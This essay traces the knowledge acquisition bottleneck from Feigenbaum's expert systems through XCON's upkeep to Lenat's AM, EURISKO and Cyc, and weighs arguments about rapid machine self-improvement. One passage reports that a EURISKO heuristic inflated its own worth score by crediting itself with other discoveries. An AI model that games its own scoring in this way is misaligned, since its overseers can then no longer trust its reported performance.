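# The knowledge acquisition bottleneck and the shift from hand-coded knowledge to learning from data

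## The bottleneck and the argument built on it

The knowledge acquisition bottleneck is the limit on what a machine can do that results from the slow work of putting human knowledge into it. The idea comes from the 1970s to the 1990s, when many AI researchers built programs by interviewing specialists and typing in what they learned. Edward Feigenbaum, a Stanford computer scientist who helped found this approach, wrote in a 1980 report that knowledge acquisition was "the critical bottleneck problem" in artificial intelligence and that doing it by hand was too slow.

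The knowledge acquisition bottleneck is a complaint about engineering, but a much larger claim seems to follow from it. If a machine is only as good as what it knows, and people have to put that knowledge in, then no machine can quickly make itself more competent.

### What an expert system contains

An expert system is a program that solves specialist problems by applying rules that its builders took from human experts. It has a knowledge base, which stores the facts and rules, and an inference engine, which applies the rules to a case. *The Art of Artificial Intelligence* (Feigenbaum, 1977) opens with an example that shows how cleanly the two can be separated. Feigenbaum's group and the Pacific Medical Center in San Francisco wanted a program, PUFF, that would diagnose lung disease from breathing tests. They already had MYCIN, a Stanford expert system whose rules dealt with infectious diseases.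 So they took out the rules about infections, kept MYCIN's inference engine, and put in 55 rules about lungs.

Under one of the 55 rules, roughly stated, there is strong evidence of emphysema if the patient meets four conditions. The airways are at least mildly obstructed, and gas passes from the lungs into the blood at least mildly less well than it should. The lungs hold at least 110 per cent of the volume predicted for this patient, and the share of air left in them after a full breath out is at least 10 points above the prediction. "Strong" means 0.9 on a scale where 1.0 is definite.

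MYCIN's engine works backwards through such rules. It starts from a possible conclusion, looks for a rule that would establish it, and checks that rule's conditions. Some conditions, such as the severity of the obstruction, are themselves conclusions that the program has to reach first. In the case that Feigenbaum prints, PUFF graded the severity from three measurements, got "moderately severe" twice and "severe" once, and concluded "moderately severe". The search ends when every condition rests on measurements or on the patient's record.

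The reasoning is simple, and the work lay in getting the rules. Feigenbaum used the term knowledge engineering for sitting with an expert and turning what the expert knows into facts and rules that a program can use. For PUFF, the engineers went through 100 chosen cases with a lung physiologist, wrote down rules, ran them on more cases and showed him the results. The gaps and wrong diagnoses sometimes surprised and sometimes frustrated him. On 150 new cases, the finished program agreed with expert diagnoses about 90 to 100 per cent of the time, depending on the disease and how close a match the group required.

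No medical textbook of the time contained those 55 rules, and Feigenbaum thought this was typical. Textbooks hold facts and rigorous methods, but experts rely mostly on "good guesses" and "good practice", rules of thumb they have built up from experience. They rarely write these rules down because an expert, he wrote, "knows more than he is aware of knowing". For the same reason, professions train people by apprenticeship as well as by books.

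### The argument in five premises

The argument against rapid self-improvement is easiest to test one part at a time. Most of the parts come from Feigenbaum and Douglas Lenat, an AI researcher who spent the 1970s and early 1980s working on programs that learn by discovery and then turned to coding common-sense knowledge by hand.

1. Competence rests mainly on specific knowledge, and much less on the method of reasoning.
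2. That knowledge enters a machine only when people write it down for the machine.
3. People write slowly, and they cannot write what they cannot state.
4. A machine that knows little learns slowly.
5. People cannot supply knowledge from beyond the frontier of human knowledge, the point past which no person or text has the next piece.

Conclusion: a machine cannot quickly raise its own competence.

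The claim about specific knowledge had the best evidence behind it. Lenat and Feigenbaum (1987), in *On the Thresholds of Knowledge*, named it the Knowledge Principle and supported it with figures from DENDRAL, a Stanford program that worked out the structure of molecules from laboratory measurements. Given the formula C20H43N, geometry alone leaves 42,867,912 possible arrangements of the atoms. Rules about how many bonds each atom can form cut that to 14,715,814. Rules of thumb for reading a mass spectrum, a record of the fragments into which a molecule breaks, cut it to 1,284,792, and basic chemistry cut it to 1,074,648. Rules for reading another measurement, nuclear magnetic resonance, then left exactly one, so it made no difference how cleverly the program searched.

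The middle three steps together shrank the list about fortyfold, and the last shrank it more than a millionfold. The last step also used new data, the resonance spectrum from an extra instrument, so the reduction was not due to the rules alone. Still, DENDRAL could not have used the spectrum without the rules, and a program with a weak method and a lot of chemistry did better than a strong method could have done with little chemistry. Lenat and Feigenbaum went further and guessed that intelligence needs no undiscovered method of reasoning.

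Lenat and Feigenbaum were just as firm that people would have to write the knowledge down. They argued that a program could not learn enough to become good at learning, so researchers would have to build up its knowledge by hand, "one piece at a time". They listed the alternatives as wishful thinking, including "If only our neural net were big enough". But the word "only" in premise 2 was already too strong when they wrote. Meta-DENDRAL, a companion to DENDRAL, used examples to work out rules for interpreting mass spectra, and King (2026), in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, counts it among the first important machine-learning systems. A defender of the premise could answer that Meta-DENDRAL learned in one narrow field, where chemists had already done the preparatory work. That is a fair answer, but it changes the premise into a claim about how far learning can go without help, which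 experiments can settle.

Premise 3 combines two claims, one about speed and one about what experts can put into words. PUFF is evidence against the claim that acquiring knowledge is slow. Feigenbaum reports that it took less than 50 hours of the expert's time and less than 20 person-weeks from the engineers. Lenat and Feigenbaum thought many useful tasks were narrow enough that 50 to 1,000 rules would make a program competent. Speed becomes a problem when a machine needs to know about everything. Lenat wanted a broad store of common knowledge as a seed for later learning, and he and Feigenbaum estimated that it would take about a million entries and two person-centuries of work, or some 24 minutes an entry at 2,000 working hours a year. People would also have to keep the store correct as the world changed, and that work would grow with the size of the store.

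Tacit knowledge is skill or judgment that its holder can use but cannot fully put into words. Feigenbaum was more hopeful about capturing it than someone who accepts the premise would be. He held that a patient outsider could draw private knowledge out of an expert by working through many specific cases. In the PUFF sessions, for example, the physiologist spotted the program's mistakes and his corrections became rules. This method works well when experts can say what is wrong with a wrong answer, but badly for skills such as riding a bicycle or recognising a face, where people can spot a failure without knowing what rule would have prevented it.

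Lenat drew Premise 4 from his experience with his own discovery programs. *When Will Machines Learn?* (Lenat, 1989) puts it as "Not knowing much implies slow learning", because people and programs mostly learn at the fringe of what they already know, where a new fact has something to connect to. Babies are a possible counterexample, since they seem to start from nothing. Lenat and Feigenbaum replied that evolution prepares newborn brains well, with senses that already pick out edges, shapes and motion, and that even so a child needs years. By 1989 Lenat listed the child's route as a real alternative for machines, though he did not choose it himself. It would mean working out what evolution built in, building that, and letting the system grow up in the world.

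A simple calculation shows how much the argument depends on this premise. Suppose a machine knows *K* facts, people add *c* facts a year by hand, and the machine learns *rK* facts a year by itself, so that it learns faster as it knows more. (Lenat and Feigenbaum drew curves of roughly this kind without giving a formula.) If *c* is 100,000 and *r* is 10 per cent, a program with 10,000 facts learns 1,000 more in a year, a hundredth of what people add. The two rates are equal at a million facts, which is *c/r*. At ten million, the program learns a million facts a year, ten times as many as people add.

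Premise 4 implies that a machine learns slowly while it knows little and faster as its knowledge grows. Lenat and Feigenbaum accepted both implications. They proposed a three-decade programme in which people would write a large knowledge base by hand, the machine would enlarge it by reading, and finally the machine would do research of its own. They predicted a long delay and then acceleration, so anyone who uses their premises to argue that machines can never improve themselves quickly is drawing a conclusion they rejected.

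Their reading machine would, however, run into the limit in premise 5. At the frontier of human knowledge, nobody has the next fact to type in or has written it down for a machine to read, so a program can learn more only by discovery. Lenat and Feigenbaum acknowledged that nobody would know whether discovery would get faster or slower beyond the frontier until a program had passed it.

### Good's intelligence explosion

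The British statistician I. J. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, imagined a machine far better than even the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so the machine could design a better machine, which could design a better one still. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion".

Given this, the five-premise argument fails at the words "could design a better machine". Machine design is a skilled trade, like diagnosing lung disease. By the Knowledge Principle, a designer gets better at it mainly by knowing more about it, so cleverness would not be enough. Each new machine would have to know something about design that its predecessor did not. People cannot hand-code that knowledge, because by Good's own definition the machine has already surpassed them.

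Good put more weight on equipment as a source of competence. He thought it "fairly probable" that if engineers could build a machine of ordinary human attainments at all, double the cost would buy an ultraintelligent one. Lenat and Feigenbaum would have answered that doubling the hardware without adding knowledge gives much the same expert, only faster. Good also considered storage and the sheer quantity of facts minor problems. He estimated that a person learns at most ten million statements in a lifetime, and a computer of his day could already hold that many. He thought the difficulty was recalling the right one at the right moment.

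The bottleneck argument can mean two different things, and people who discuss it do not always make clear which they mean. One is that machines will be slow to reach human competence because people are slow to write down what they know. Premises 1 to 4 support this version. If it holds, Good's first ultraintelligent machine is a long way off, but it does not rule out an intelligence explosion after that machine is built. This version fails once someone finds another way to get what people know into a machine.

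Or it can mean a limit on going past human competence. Machines could absorb every book ever written without refuting this version, because books contain only what people already know. But premise 5 is too weak to establish it, because a machine might quickly find knowledge that people cannot supply. The argument also needs the premise that discovery is slow for anyone, however able. Lenat and Feigenbaum offered something close to this premise in a separate argument about the value of running many processors at once. They observed that a million people working on cancer would not find a cure in a fifth of a second, because each experiment takes months or years and its results determine which experiments are worth doing next. If most discovery is like that, a machine past the frontier of human knowledge has to wait for experimental results, as people do. Mathematics and programming seem less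 subject to this delay, since a machine can often check a proof or run a program without waiting for a physical experiment. The dispute over an intelligence explosion depends largely on which kind of discovery is needed to design better machines.

### Learning from data

The main alternative to writing knowledge into a program by hand is to let the program adjust itself to examples. A programmer writes a formula with adjustable numbers, called parameters, and gives them arbitrary starting values. She also chooses a measure of how far the formula's answers are from the recorded ones. The program then goes through the examples repeatedly, shifting each parameter slightly in whichever direction reduces the error. In the simplest case, there is one parameter, *w*, the prediction is *w* times *x*, and the only example pairs *x* = 2 with the answer 6. If *w* starts at 0, the prediction is 0, which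 is 6 too low. A standard correction multiplies the error by *x* and adds a fixed fraction of the result to *w*. With a fraction of 0.2, *w* becomes 2.4 and the prediction 4.8. The next round gives *w* = 2.88 and a prediction of 5.76, and further rounds bring *w* arbitrarily close to 3, a value the programmer never entered. A modern neural network, a large formula loosely inspired by the connections between brain cells, goes through the same process with billions of parameters.

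The hope of teaching machines instead of programming them is older than expert systems. Alan Turing's *Intelligent Machinery*, a 1948 report for Britain's National Physical Laboratory, describes an "unorganized machine" that a teacher would educate with rewards and punishments, and suggests that an infant's cortex is such a machine. Like Turing, Good did not assume that anyone would have to write in a machine's knowledge. He thought his ultraintelligent machine would probably be a vast artificial neural network that people would instruct as they instruct a child.

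Using this method for PUFF's task would eliminate most of the interviews. The 110 per cent threshold for lung volume came out of long sessions with a physiologist. A learning program would look for its own threshold in a file of past patients' measurements and diagnoses. The physiologist would not need to explain how he reached those diagnoses, so the method avoids much of the trouble with tacit knowledge as well as the slow typing. The program would still depend on his judgement, because the diagnoses in the file are his. If it learned to match them perfectly, it would diagnose as well as he does and make the same mistakes.

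## Expert systems, 1965 to 1990: what it took to write knowledge by hand

DENDRAL, a Stanford chemistry program dating from 1965, cut nearly 43 million candidate molecules to one. Lenat and Feigenbaum pointed out that matching this speed-up with hardware would have taken about 43 million processors, whereas even then one could ask the chemists who solved such problems for a living.

R1, an expert system that configured computer orders, is a second example of knowledge replacing search. Digital Equipment Corporation let customers choose the parts of a VAX computer, so most orders were unique, and somebody had to work out what was missing and where each part went. In *The Formative Years*, his 1981 account of building R1 at Carnegie Mellon University, McDermott estimates that a typical order took about 1,000 steps, with an average of three possible paths at each. A program that explored every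 path would have to try 3^1000, a number with 478 digits. R1 followed one path and never had to go back, because its rules were detailed enough for it to choose an acceptable step each time. The number of paths overstates the difficulty, since it often made no difference which rule R1 applied next. Still, Digital had already failed three times to automate the job with ordinary programming.

### Writing the rules

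McDermott began in December 1978 with several days at Digital, where an engineer who had already divided the task into smaller ones gave him two manuals. He then wrote about 250 rules in three person-months, enough to handle simple orders. Roughly, one rule makes R1 turn to checking panel space when it is placing circuit boards, the next board is a terminal interface with no panel space assigned to it, and a suitable slot is free.

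McDermott then ran cases and corrected errors, as Feigenbaum's group had done for PUFF. When one of Digital's experts objected to a configuration, McDermott asked when R1's choice would be wrong and what it should do instead. The answer usually reminded the expert of related situations, so a single mistake could yield several rules. In the spring of 1979 McDermott guessed that R1 had about half the knowledge it needed. By September it had 750 rules, three times as many as in the spring, so the true figure was a third. Special cases had taken twice as many rules as the basic task.

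R1 also needed eight to ten facts about each of 420 components. Collecting them required no expert judgement, but Digital had no single source for the information and much of it was on paper. The work took another three person-months.

Digital then tested R1 on its 50 most recent orders. Six experts spent eight hours on the first order, two hours on the second and about an hour on each of the rest. They found 12 mistakes, 10 of them at a finer level of detail than the company's human configurers worked out. Digital put R1 into regular use in January 1980, after a little less than one person-year of work.

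That is about 15 rules a week, while PUFF's original 55 rules were written at about three a week. For comparison, MYCIN had about 500 rules and a later version of PUFF had about 250. As with PUFF, slow rule-writing was not the obstacle at this scale.

McDermott thought he had been lucky in his task, however. He and Digital had nearly started with an older family of computers, the PDP-11, which had more than ten times as many components and vaguer constraints on how they fitted together. He believed that Digital would then never have adopted R1. Expertise can also be harder to collect than it was at Digital. Bobrow, Mittal and Stefik (1986), in *Expert Systems*, describe Pride, a Xerox program to help engineers design the paper paths inside copiers. Its builders found that the knowledge was scattered among specialists in different technologies, and that some engineers who produced plausible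 designs could not analyse whether those designs would work.

### Keeping the rules correct

Digital developed R1 into a product named XCON. Bobrow and colleagues report that the company put more than 50 person-years into it after the prototype, while the number of rules grew from 700 to about 3,500. That is about 56 rules per person-year, less than a tenth of McDermott's rate. This figure somewhat understates how fast Digital wrote rules, because the 50 person-years included other work, such as rebuilding the rule language to make it run faster.

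Bobrow and colleagues also break down some 2,500 of the new rules by purpose. About half refined what the program already knew, 35 per cent dealt with new types of computer (including the PDP-11), and 15 per cent extended the job to tasks such as laying out cables. If all the refinements concerned the original task, that task eventually needed around 1,950 rules, nearly three times as many as the version that Digital's experts had approved. This is not far from Lenat and Feigenbaum's estimate that a competent program would need about as many rules again to get most of the way to full expertise. However, their estimate assumes a fixed task, and Digital's expanded.

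By 1987, XCON had 6,200 rules. *Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME* (Soloway, Bachant and Jensen, 1987) reports that about half of the rules changed every year and that the program was getting harder to change, although it still performed satisfactorily. Digital was already writing a successor in a new rule language, RIME, mainly to make the system easier to maintain.

One likely reason for the difficulty is the way rules interact. When R1 had 750 rules, McDermott found it straightforward to add more. Each rule stated the situations in which it applied, and if two rules applied at once, R1 generally used the more specific. A new, specific rule could therefore displace an old, general one that no one had edited, and an engineer had to foresee where that would happen. There are about 280,000 pairs among 750 rules and about 19 million among 6,200. McDermott had grouped the rules by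 subtask, so most pairs never applied at the same time, but the number of possible conflicts still grew much faster than the number of rules. MYCIN had a similar problem on a smaller scale, since people who had not written its rules found them hard to modify.

Upkeep can also stop a knowledge base from growing. Suppose a team can write or rewrite *c* rules a year, and a share *u* of the existing rules needs rewriting each year. A knowledge base of *K* rules then grows by *c* − *uK* rules a year, so it stops growing when *K* reaches *c/u*. If *u* is one half, as at Digital, the limit is the number of rules the team can write in two years. The real limit would be higher if changing a rule is quicker than writing one. It also depends heavily on the subject. Bobrow and colleagues describe DENDRAL's knowledge of how to read spectra as fairly static, so *u* for chemistry was close to zero and the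 rules could keep accumulating.

The argument that writing knowledge by hand is slow is therefore much stronger for subjects that keep changing. A program meant to cover the world in general would more often deal with changing subjects, as XCON did, than with stable ones, as DENDRAL did.

### Brittleness

Expert systems were brittle, meaning that they did well inside their subject but failed abruptly just outside it. Lenat and Feigenbaum give the example of a program for diagnosing skin diseases that, given a ten-year-old car with reddish spots on its body, might conclude that the car had measles. The rule about spots works for patients, but it doesn't require the body to be alive because neither the doctor nor the engineer would have thought to mention that.

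The usual method of correction does little to prevent this. Experts can fix a rule only after somebody brings them a case it gets wrong, and those cases come from the program's normal work. Bobrow and colleagues add that such programs often contained no statement of where their knowledge stopped applying, so they could not flag a case as one for somebody else. They also had nothing more basic to reason from. MYCIN, for example, linked symptoms to diseases without any model of the human body or of how a disease produces a symptom.

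People have limits too, but Lenat and Feigenbaum thought people fail more gradually than programs. An engineer facing an unfamiliar circuit can use general knowledge of electronics, compare the current to water and look for a leak, or switch the circuit off and on again. Lenat and Feigenbaum concluded that programs needed a similar stock of common sense. Cyc was meant to supply it, and the project had taken a person-century of work by the time Lenat published *CYC* (1995).

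### Getting rules with less labour

Researchers tried to make it easier for experts to correct these systems. Randall Davis at Stanford built TEIRESIAS in the 1970s so that a doctor could correct MYCIN without going through an engineer. The doctor first had to notice a mistake. If MYCIN had reached a wrong conclusion, TEIRESIAS displayed the rules that had led to it. If MYCIN had missed a conclusion, TEIRESIAS listed the rules that could have established it and marked the condition that had failed in each. The doctor traced the error to a faulty or missing rule and typed a correction in a restricted form of English. TEIRESIAS then compared the new rule with existing ones on the same subject. If most of those included a condition about, say, how the infection had entered the body and the new one did not, TEIRESIAS gave the doctor the option of adding it.

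Paul Compton and R. Jansen proposed ripple-down rules in 1988 to address upkeep more directly. They had maintained GARVAN-ES1, an Australian expert system that interpreted thyroid tests. They had come to believe that experts explain a conclusion by constructing a justification for the case in front of them, not by reporting how they reached it, and that this justification may not hold for other cases. In their method, the expert therefore attaches an exception to an old rule instead of editing it.

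For example, suppose a program that recommends sports has the rule "if it is sunny and cool, play tennis". On a sunny, cool and windy day, the expert recommends squash instead, so she adds "except if it is windy, play squash" beneath the tennis rule. The program keeps past cases and accepts the exception only if it does not apply to any case that the tennis rule got right. The new rule is used only where the tennis rule would have applied, so it cannot change conclusions elsewhere. This avoids much of the interaction between rules that made XCON hard to change, and at least one company, Pacific Knowledge Systems, has sold software that uses the method. However, an expert may have to make the same correction under several rules, and someone must still catch an error before each correction.

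Rule induction, in which a program derives rules from examples, removes more of the work. A chemistry journal published 33 of Meta-DENDRAL's rules for interpreting mass spectra. The rules covered a small area, groups of steroids for which chemists had not yet worked out rules, so interviews could not have supplied them.

In 1980, Ryszard Michalski and Richard Chilausky compared rules obtained from an expert with rules learned from data for diagnosing 15 soybean diseases. They described each plant by 35 features, such as the month, the rainfall and the condition of the leaves. They obtained one set of rules by interviewing a plant pathologist, and their program AQ11 derived the other from 290 plants whose disease was already known. On 340 other plants, AQ11's rules ranked the correct disease first 97.6 per cent of the time, while the expert's rules did so 71.8 per cent of the time.

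This is quite strong evidence that writing down an expert's rules can lose a lot of what the expert knows. It is weaker evidence that machines could do without experts, because people had chosen the 35 features and diagnosed the training cases. The test plants also came from the same collection as the training plants, which favours rules fitted to that collection. Induction would also have had limited use for one of XCON's main problems, because when Digital released a new component, there were no past orders containing it to learn from.

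### Why the industry shrank

*Knowledge Science and Technology* (Gaines, 2000) reprints a 1985 forecast that the AI market would grow from $719 million that year to $4.2 billion in 1990, but nothing like this growth seems to have happened. Teknowledge, which grew out of Stanford's expert-system research in 1981, still existed in 2000, but with about 50 employees and $12 million a year in revenue. Gaines also traced the vendors on a list of more than 60 expert-system products and found that most were gone.

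It is tempting to blame the knowledge acquisition bottleneck, but XCON does not fit that explanation well. 

According to *Configuration with R1/XCon*, an undated university teaching page, the program had processed 80,000 orders by 1986 and was saving Digital an estimated $25 million a year. At an assumed $100,000 each, fifty full-time engineers would have cost a fifth of that. Bobrow and colleagues also call the upkeep expensive but well worth it.

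MYCIN fits the idea of a knowledge acquisition bottleneck even less well. In a blinded trial that Victor Yu and colleagues published in 1979, specialists rated MYCIN's treatment recommendations for meningitis acceptable 65 per cent of the time, while the ratings for five Stanford faculty members ranged from 42.5 to 62.5 per cent. MYCIN had the knowledge, but hospitals never used it routinely. Doctors had to sit at a terminal and type in answers about the patient, which did not suit work on a ward. PUFF, which took its data from breathing tests the laboratory already ran, did go into regular use. McDermott also says that more of the R1 effort went into preparing people at Digital to work with such a program than into artificial intelligence.

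Much of the missing revenue was in hardware. In the 1985 forecast, AI computers made up $1.57 billion of the 1990 market and expert systems only $810 million. Many of those computers were specialized machines for running Lisp, the main AI programming language, and their market collapsed in the late 1980s once cheaper general-purpose workstations could do the same work.

Overselling also did damage. Digital nearly cancelled R1 three times, and Bobrow and colleagues blamed the word "expert", which led people to expect a finished specialist when the prototype was still making mistakes. Early demonstrations encouraged such hopes, because a convincing one took months while a dependable product took decades of labour. That gap may explain why two descriptions from 1987 differ so much. Lenat and Feigenbaum wrote that thousands of expert systems had "mushroomed" across industry, while Lindenmayer,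 Vick and Rosenthal (1987), in *Maintaining an Expert System for the Hubble Space Telescope Ground Support*, called theirs one of very few rule-based systems ever to enter operation. Both can be roughly right if most of the thousands were prototypes.

Acquisition and upkeep probably did limit how many tasks were worth automating, because few companies had a problem as valuable as Digital's. But the fall in sales is poor evidence for the bottleneck, and XCON's yearly rewriting is much better. Part of the decline was also just a change of name. Gaines describes how ordinary business software absorbed the technology as "business rules", and how some expert systems stayed in use. At an Eli Lilly fermentation plant, one took over routine monitoring from a specialist named Phil, saving him 40 hours a month. It paged him or an assistant when it detected a problem or could not classify what it found,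 and his colleagues called it "Phil in a box". Phil and many of the plant's other experienced staff took early retirement in 1993, and a trade magazine published an article on the program as late as 2000.

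## AM, EURISKO and Cyc: programs meant to extend their own knowledge

An expert system stopped improving when its builders stopped adding rules. Lenat wrote two programs, AM and EURISKO, that he hoped would keep improving without him. Both eventually stopped producing good ideas. He concluded that they had started with too little knowledge, and he created Cyc to try to supply enough.

### AM

Lenat finished AM, his doctoral project at Stanford, in 1976. He gave it 115 elementary concepts, mostly about sets, and 243 heuristics, or rules of thumb about what to try next and what counts as interesting. He gave it no data and no particular problem to solve.

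AM kept a record for each concept, with fields for its definition, examples, generalizations and estimated worth. It also kept a list of tasks, such as finding examples of a concept, and scored each task by the reasons for doing it. AM took the highest-scoring task and applied whichever heuristics fitted. A heuristic could fill in a field, create a new concept, add tasks to the list or change a score. For example, a conjecture counted as interesting if AM used it often.

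When AM looks for examples of equal lists, it tries pairs of lists and finds that they rarely match. One heuristic suggests loosening a test that rarely succeeds. The test for equality is a short Lisp program that compares the first items of two lists and then compares the rest in the same way. If AM deletes the comparison of first items, the program tests only whether the lists have the same length, which is close to the idea of a number. AM could instead keep only that comparison, but testing whether two lists begin with the same item leads to little of interest.

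AM got as far as prime numbers and Goldbach's conjecture that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. Lenat added the familiar names when he recognised what it had found.

AM's discoveries eventually tapered off. By Lenat's later count, each discovery drew on about two dozen heuristics, and each heuristic contributed to about two dozen discoveries. If both figures are right, AM made about as many discoveries as it had heuristics. It could not make new heuristics. It fell back on rudimentary arithmetic and ended with a warning that no task on its list scored above 200 out of 1,000. In *EURISKO* (1983), Lenat attributed the failure to AM's inability to develop heuristics suited to the new subjects it had opened up, such as number theory.

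It is also unclear how much AM did with the knowledge Lenat said he had given it. In 1984, Graeme Ritchie and Keith Hanna pointed out that his descriptions of the program were vague and sometimes inconsistent, and he had not published the code. Lenat and John Seely Brown replied that most of this was misunderstanding, but acknowledged that the code for notions such as "similar to" and "not often" contained a good deal of knowledge about mathematics. So AM started with more knowledge than its 115 concepts and 243 heuristics, and that knowledge still ran out.

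### EURISKO

The obvious remedy was to have the program explore heuristics too, but this was harder than Lenat expected. AM had worked largely because a small change to a short Lisp program often gives another meaningful mathematical function. Heuristics were much longer pieces of code, and a small change almost always turned them into nonsense.

Lenat therefore split each heuristic in EURISKO into dozens of labelled parts. One part held a quick test of whether the heuristic might apply, another held a full test, and others specified the concepts it should create or the conjectures it should make. Each part was short and had a known purpose, so changing one usually produced another sensible heuristic.

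In one run, EURISKO applied a heuristic for generalizing successful rules to H12, a rule that required several conditions to hold together. It replaced the "and" between the conditions with "or". The new version passed the quick test much more often but was useful no more often. EURISKO deleted it and wrote several heuristics that would have prevented the mistake. One of them, against replacing "and" with "or" in a heuristic's conditions, became permanent. EURISKO had made a small improvement to its own method of improving heuristics.

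EURISKO is best known for winning tournaments of the wargame Traveller Trillion Credit Squadron, in which each player designs a fleet of spaceships within a fixed budget. Lenat entered 146 concepts by hand to describe the game, along with a conventional fleet of about 20 large ships. EURISKO varied the fleet, simulated battles, compared winners with losers and turned the differences into design rules. After about 1,300 hours of computer time it had a fleet of 96 ships, most of them slow and heavily armoured with many small weapons. The fleet won the 1981 national tournament, although nobody connected with the program had played the game before. The organisers changed the rules, and EURISKO won again in 1982 with ships that were mostly fast and had no armour. The changes had made many of its old designs useless or illegal, but its more general design rules, such as choosing nearly extreme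 values, still worked.

After every 12 hours or so of EURISKO's machine time, Lenat went through the results, removed heuristics he thought were wrong and rewarded those he liked. He credited the win 60 per cent to himself and 40 per cent to EURISKO, and thought neither could have won alone. Many of the discoveries were loopholes in the rules. For instance, a hit on a ship's crew reduced it to the next lower power of ten, so EURISKO put 101 people on ships that needed 99. The first hit left 100, which was still enough. Lenat thought the program's lack of common sense had helped it find such loopholes, because it had few preconceptions about what a fleet should look like.

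EURISKO had mixed results in other fields. In 500 hours on elementary mathematics, it considered about a thousand new concepts, 200 of which Lenat judged interesting. It also produced 11 valuable heuristics, but nothing powerful that was specific to set theory or number theory. It did better in chip design, where it came up with a compact device that computed two logical functions at once. Lenat estimated that about one in every 500 plausible candidates was an interesting device.

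EURISKO could also rewrite its own code, the ability that made it most like the self-improving machine Good had imagined. Every change it made to the code that chose its tasks introduced a bug. One new heuristic earned a worth of 999 out of 1,000 by adding its own name to the list of discoverers whenever EURISKO made a valuable conjecture. Lenat had to find the cause himself, which took some time. A program that can alter its own scoring can raise its score without getting any better. Lenat eventually had to put some of the code where EURISKO could not change it.

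EURISKO did well where it could test ideas by simulating a battle or a circuit. But Lenat also argued that such a program cannot get beyond the knowledge in its simulator, however many heuristics it has. Given a simulator built on Newton's laws, he wrote, it might find those laws but would not find Einstein's.

Lenat nevertheless thought both programs had stalled because they started with too little knowledge. He and Feigenbaum compared them to a campfire too small and too far from the trees to start a forest fire. Lenat had expected computer time to be the limit, but he now thought the programs had needed to start with a large share of what everybody knows. In Wired's *CYC-O* (1994), he recalled noticing in about 1983 that nearly every branch of AI was held back by the same problem, a lack of common sense.

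The diagnosis is plausible, but Lenat did not test it with either program. He did not give EURISKO ten times as much knowledge and see whether it ran for longer. His 1983 paper gives two other explanations for the weak results in mathematics: people had already searched the subject thoroughly, and he had organised the program's mathematical knowledge too rigidly. EURISKO's greatest success, the tournament, came in a subject where he thought common sense would have got in the way.

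### The three rates

The diagnosis led Lenat and Feigenbaum to the premise that a machine that knows little learns slowly, which they named "Knowledge Facilitates Learning (Catch 22)". They reasoned that learning, like any other task, depends on specific knowledge. A learner with no theory of a subject can draw endless generalizations from the evidence but has no quick way to tell which will be useful.

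A machine that could read would not have to discover everything for itself, but reading also takes knowledge. In "The box is in the pen" and "The ink is in the pen", a reader can tell which kind of pen the writer meant only by knowing the sizes of boxes and pens. Someone who reads that Napoleon died on St Helena and that Wellington was saddened can infer that Wellington outlived Napoleon and heard the news, though the text states neither. A machine cannot get its common sense from books if it needs common sense to read them, so Lenat and Feigenbaum wanted people to write the first large store of it by hand.

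They drew a graph to show how the machine would eventually take over the work of acquiring knowledge. It plots how fast a program gains knowledge against how much it already has, with one curve for each way of gaining it.

The rate of hand-coding is roughly constant, because people type at much the same speed however much the program knows. It might fall slightly as related entries become harder to find, or rise slightly as coders find more entries to copy and edit. The rate of learning from language starts near zero and overtakes hand-coding as the program understands more of what it reads. Both rates fall to zero at the frontier of human knowledge. The rate of discovery also starts near zero and keeps accelerating as the program's knowledge grows. For most of that range, discovery is slower than reading, because looking something up is quicker than rediscovering it.

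Suppose, for illustration, that 20 coders each enter 5,000 items a year, 100,000 in total, and that reading yields 0.2 items a year for every item the program already knows. Reading then adds items faster than the coders do once the program has 500,000 items, which the coders alone would take five years to enter. If the program reads from the start, it has 500,000 × (e^(0.2*t*) − 1) items after *t* years, so it reaches 500,000 in about three and a half years and a million in about five and a half. With a yield of 0.02, the crossing point is five million items, which the coders alone would take 50 years to enter.

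The plan therefore depended on how much a program could learn from reading, which nobody had measured. The only programs on the graph were in the flat part at the far left. AM and EURISKO had also made fewer discoveries as they ran, although the curve implied they should make more. Lenat and Feigenbaum could answer that both programs knew too little for the curve to have started rising. That answer is consistent, but only an enormous knowledge base could test it.

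Lenat and Feigenbaum thought a large knowledge base was feasible because people know less than one might suppose. One estimate multiplied 30,000 encyclopedia articles by 30 entries each to get 900,000. Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI, assumed that people form four lasting memories an hour from birth to adulthood, or about 800,000 over 200,000 hours. Both estimates come to about a million, but they count different things, so their agreement isn't very strong evidence. Lenat and Feigenbaum guessed that a machine would need only 20 to 50 per cent of that total.

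### Cyc

Lenat began Cyc in 1984 at MCC, a research consortium in Austin, Texas. In *Evaluating CYC*, Davis (2016) calls it the largest and best-known attempt to write common sense down by hand. The original plan was to encode 400 sample encyclopedia articles, one of each kind, and then about 30,000 more by copying and editing the first 400.

Lenat's team soon decided that the articles mattered less than what each author had assumed the reader already knew, and concentrated on that assumed knowledge. If an article describes using up coke to turn ore into metal, for example, the reader needs to know that metal is worth more than coke or ore. Lenat (1995) gives typical entries: people have to be awake to eat, and half a lump of peanut butter is a lump of peanut butter, while half a table is not a table. Hardly anybody writes such things down, because other people would find them confusing or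 insulting.

Coders entered each assertion in CycL, a formal language based on logic. "Humans are mortal" became a statement that for any *x*, if *x* is human, then *x* is mortal. To cope with contradictions, they grouped assertions into contexts called microtheories, so that "Socrates is alive" could be true in the context of 420 BC and false in today's. General-purpose logical inference was too slow over so many assertions, so programmers eventually added more than a thousand special-purpose reasoning modules to speed it up.

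Because Cyc used logic, its coders had to settle questions that ordinary speakers can ignore. Lenat and his colleague R. V. Guha treated a substance such as gold as the set of all its pieces. Copeland, in *CYC: A Case Study in Ontological Engineering* (1997), objects that a company can own the manufacturing rights to a substance but not to a set, which is a mathematical object. Substances can also come into existence, as the artificial element einsteinium did, whereas sets are timeless. Lenat thought imperfect categories were tolerable because they mainly meant making extra entries. A Japanese project had divided the world into things with souls and things without, and put large trees in one group and small trees in the other. Its builders then had to record twice that trees need water, but the program could still use the fact. Lenat's argument works for awkward categories but is less convincing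 against Copeland's examples, where the category itself permits false conclusions.

Liu (2025), in *Obituary for Cyc*, gives totals for the project that can be set against the 1987 estimate.

| | Lenat and Feigenbaum's estimate | Outcome according to Liu |
|---|---|---|
| Size | Under 1 million frames | About 30 million assertions |
| Labour | About 200 person-years | 2,000 person-years |
| Cost | $50 million | $200 million |
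| Time | About 10 years | About 40 years, without reaching the goal |

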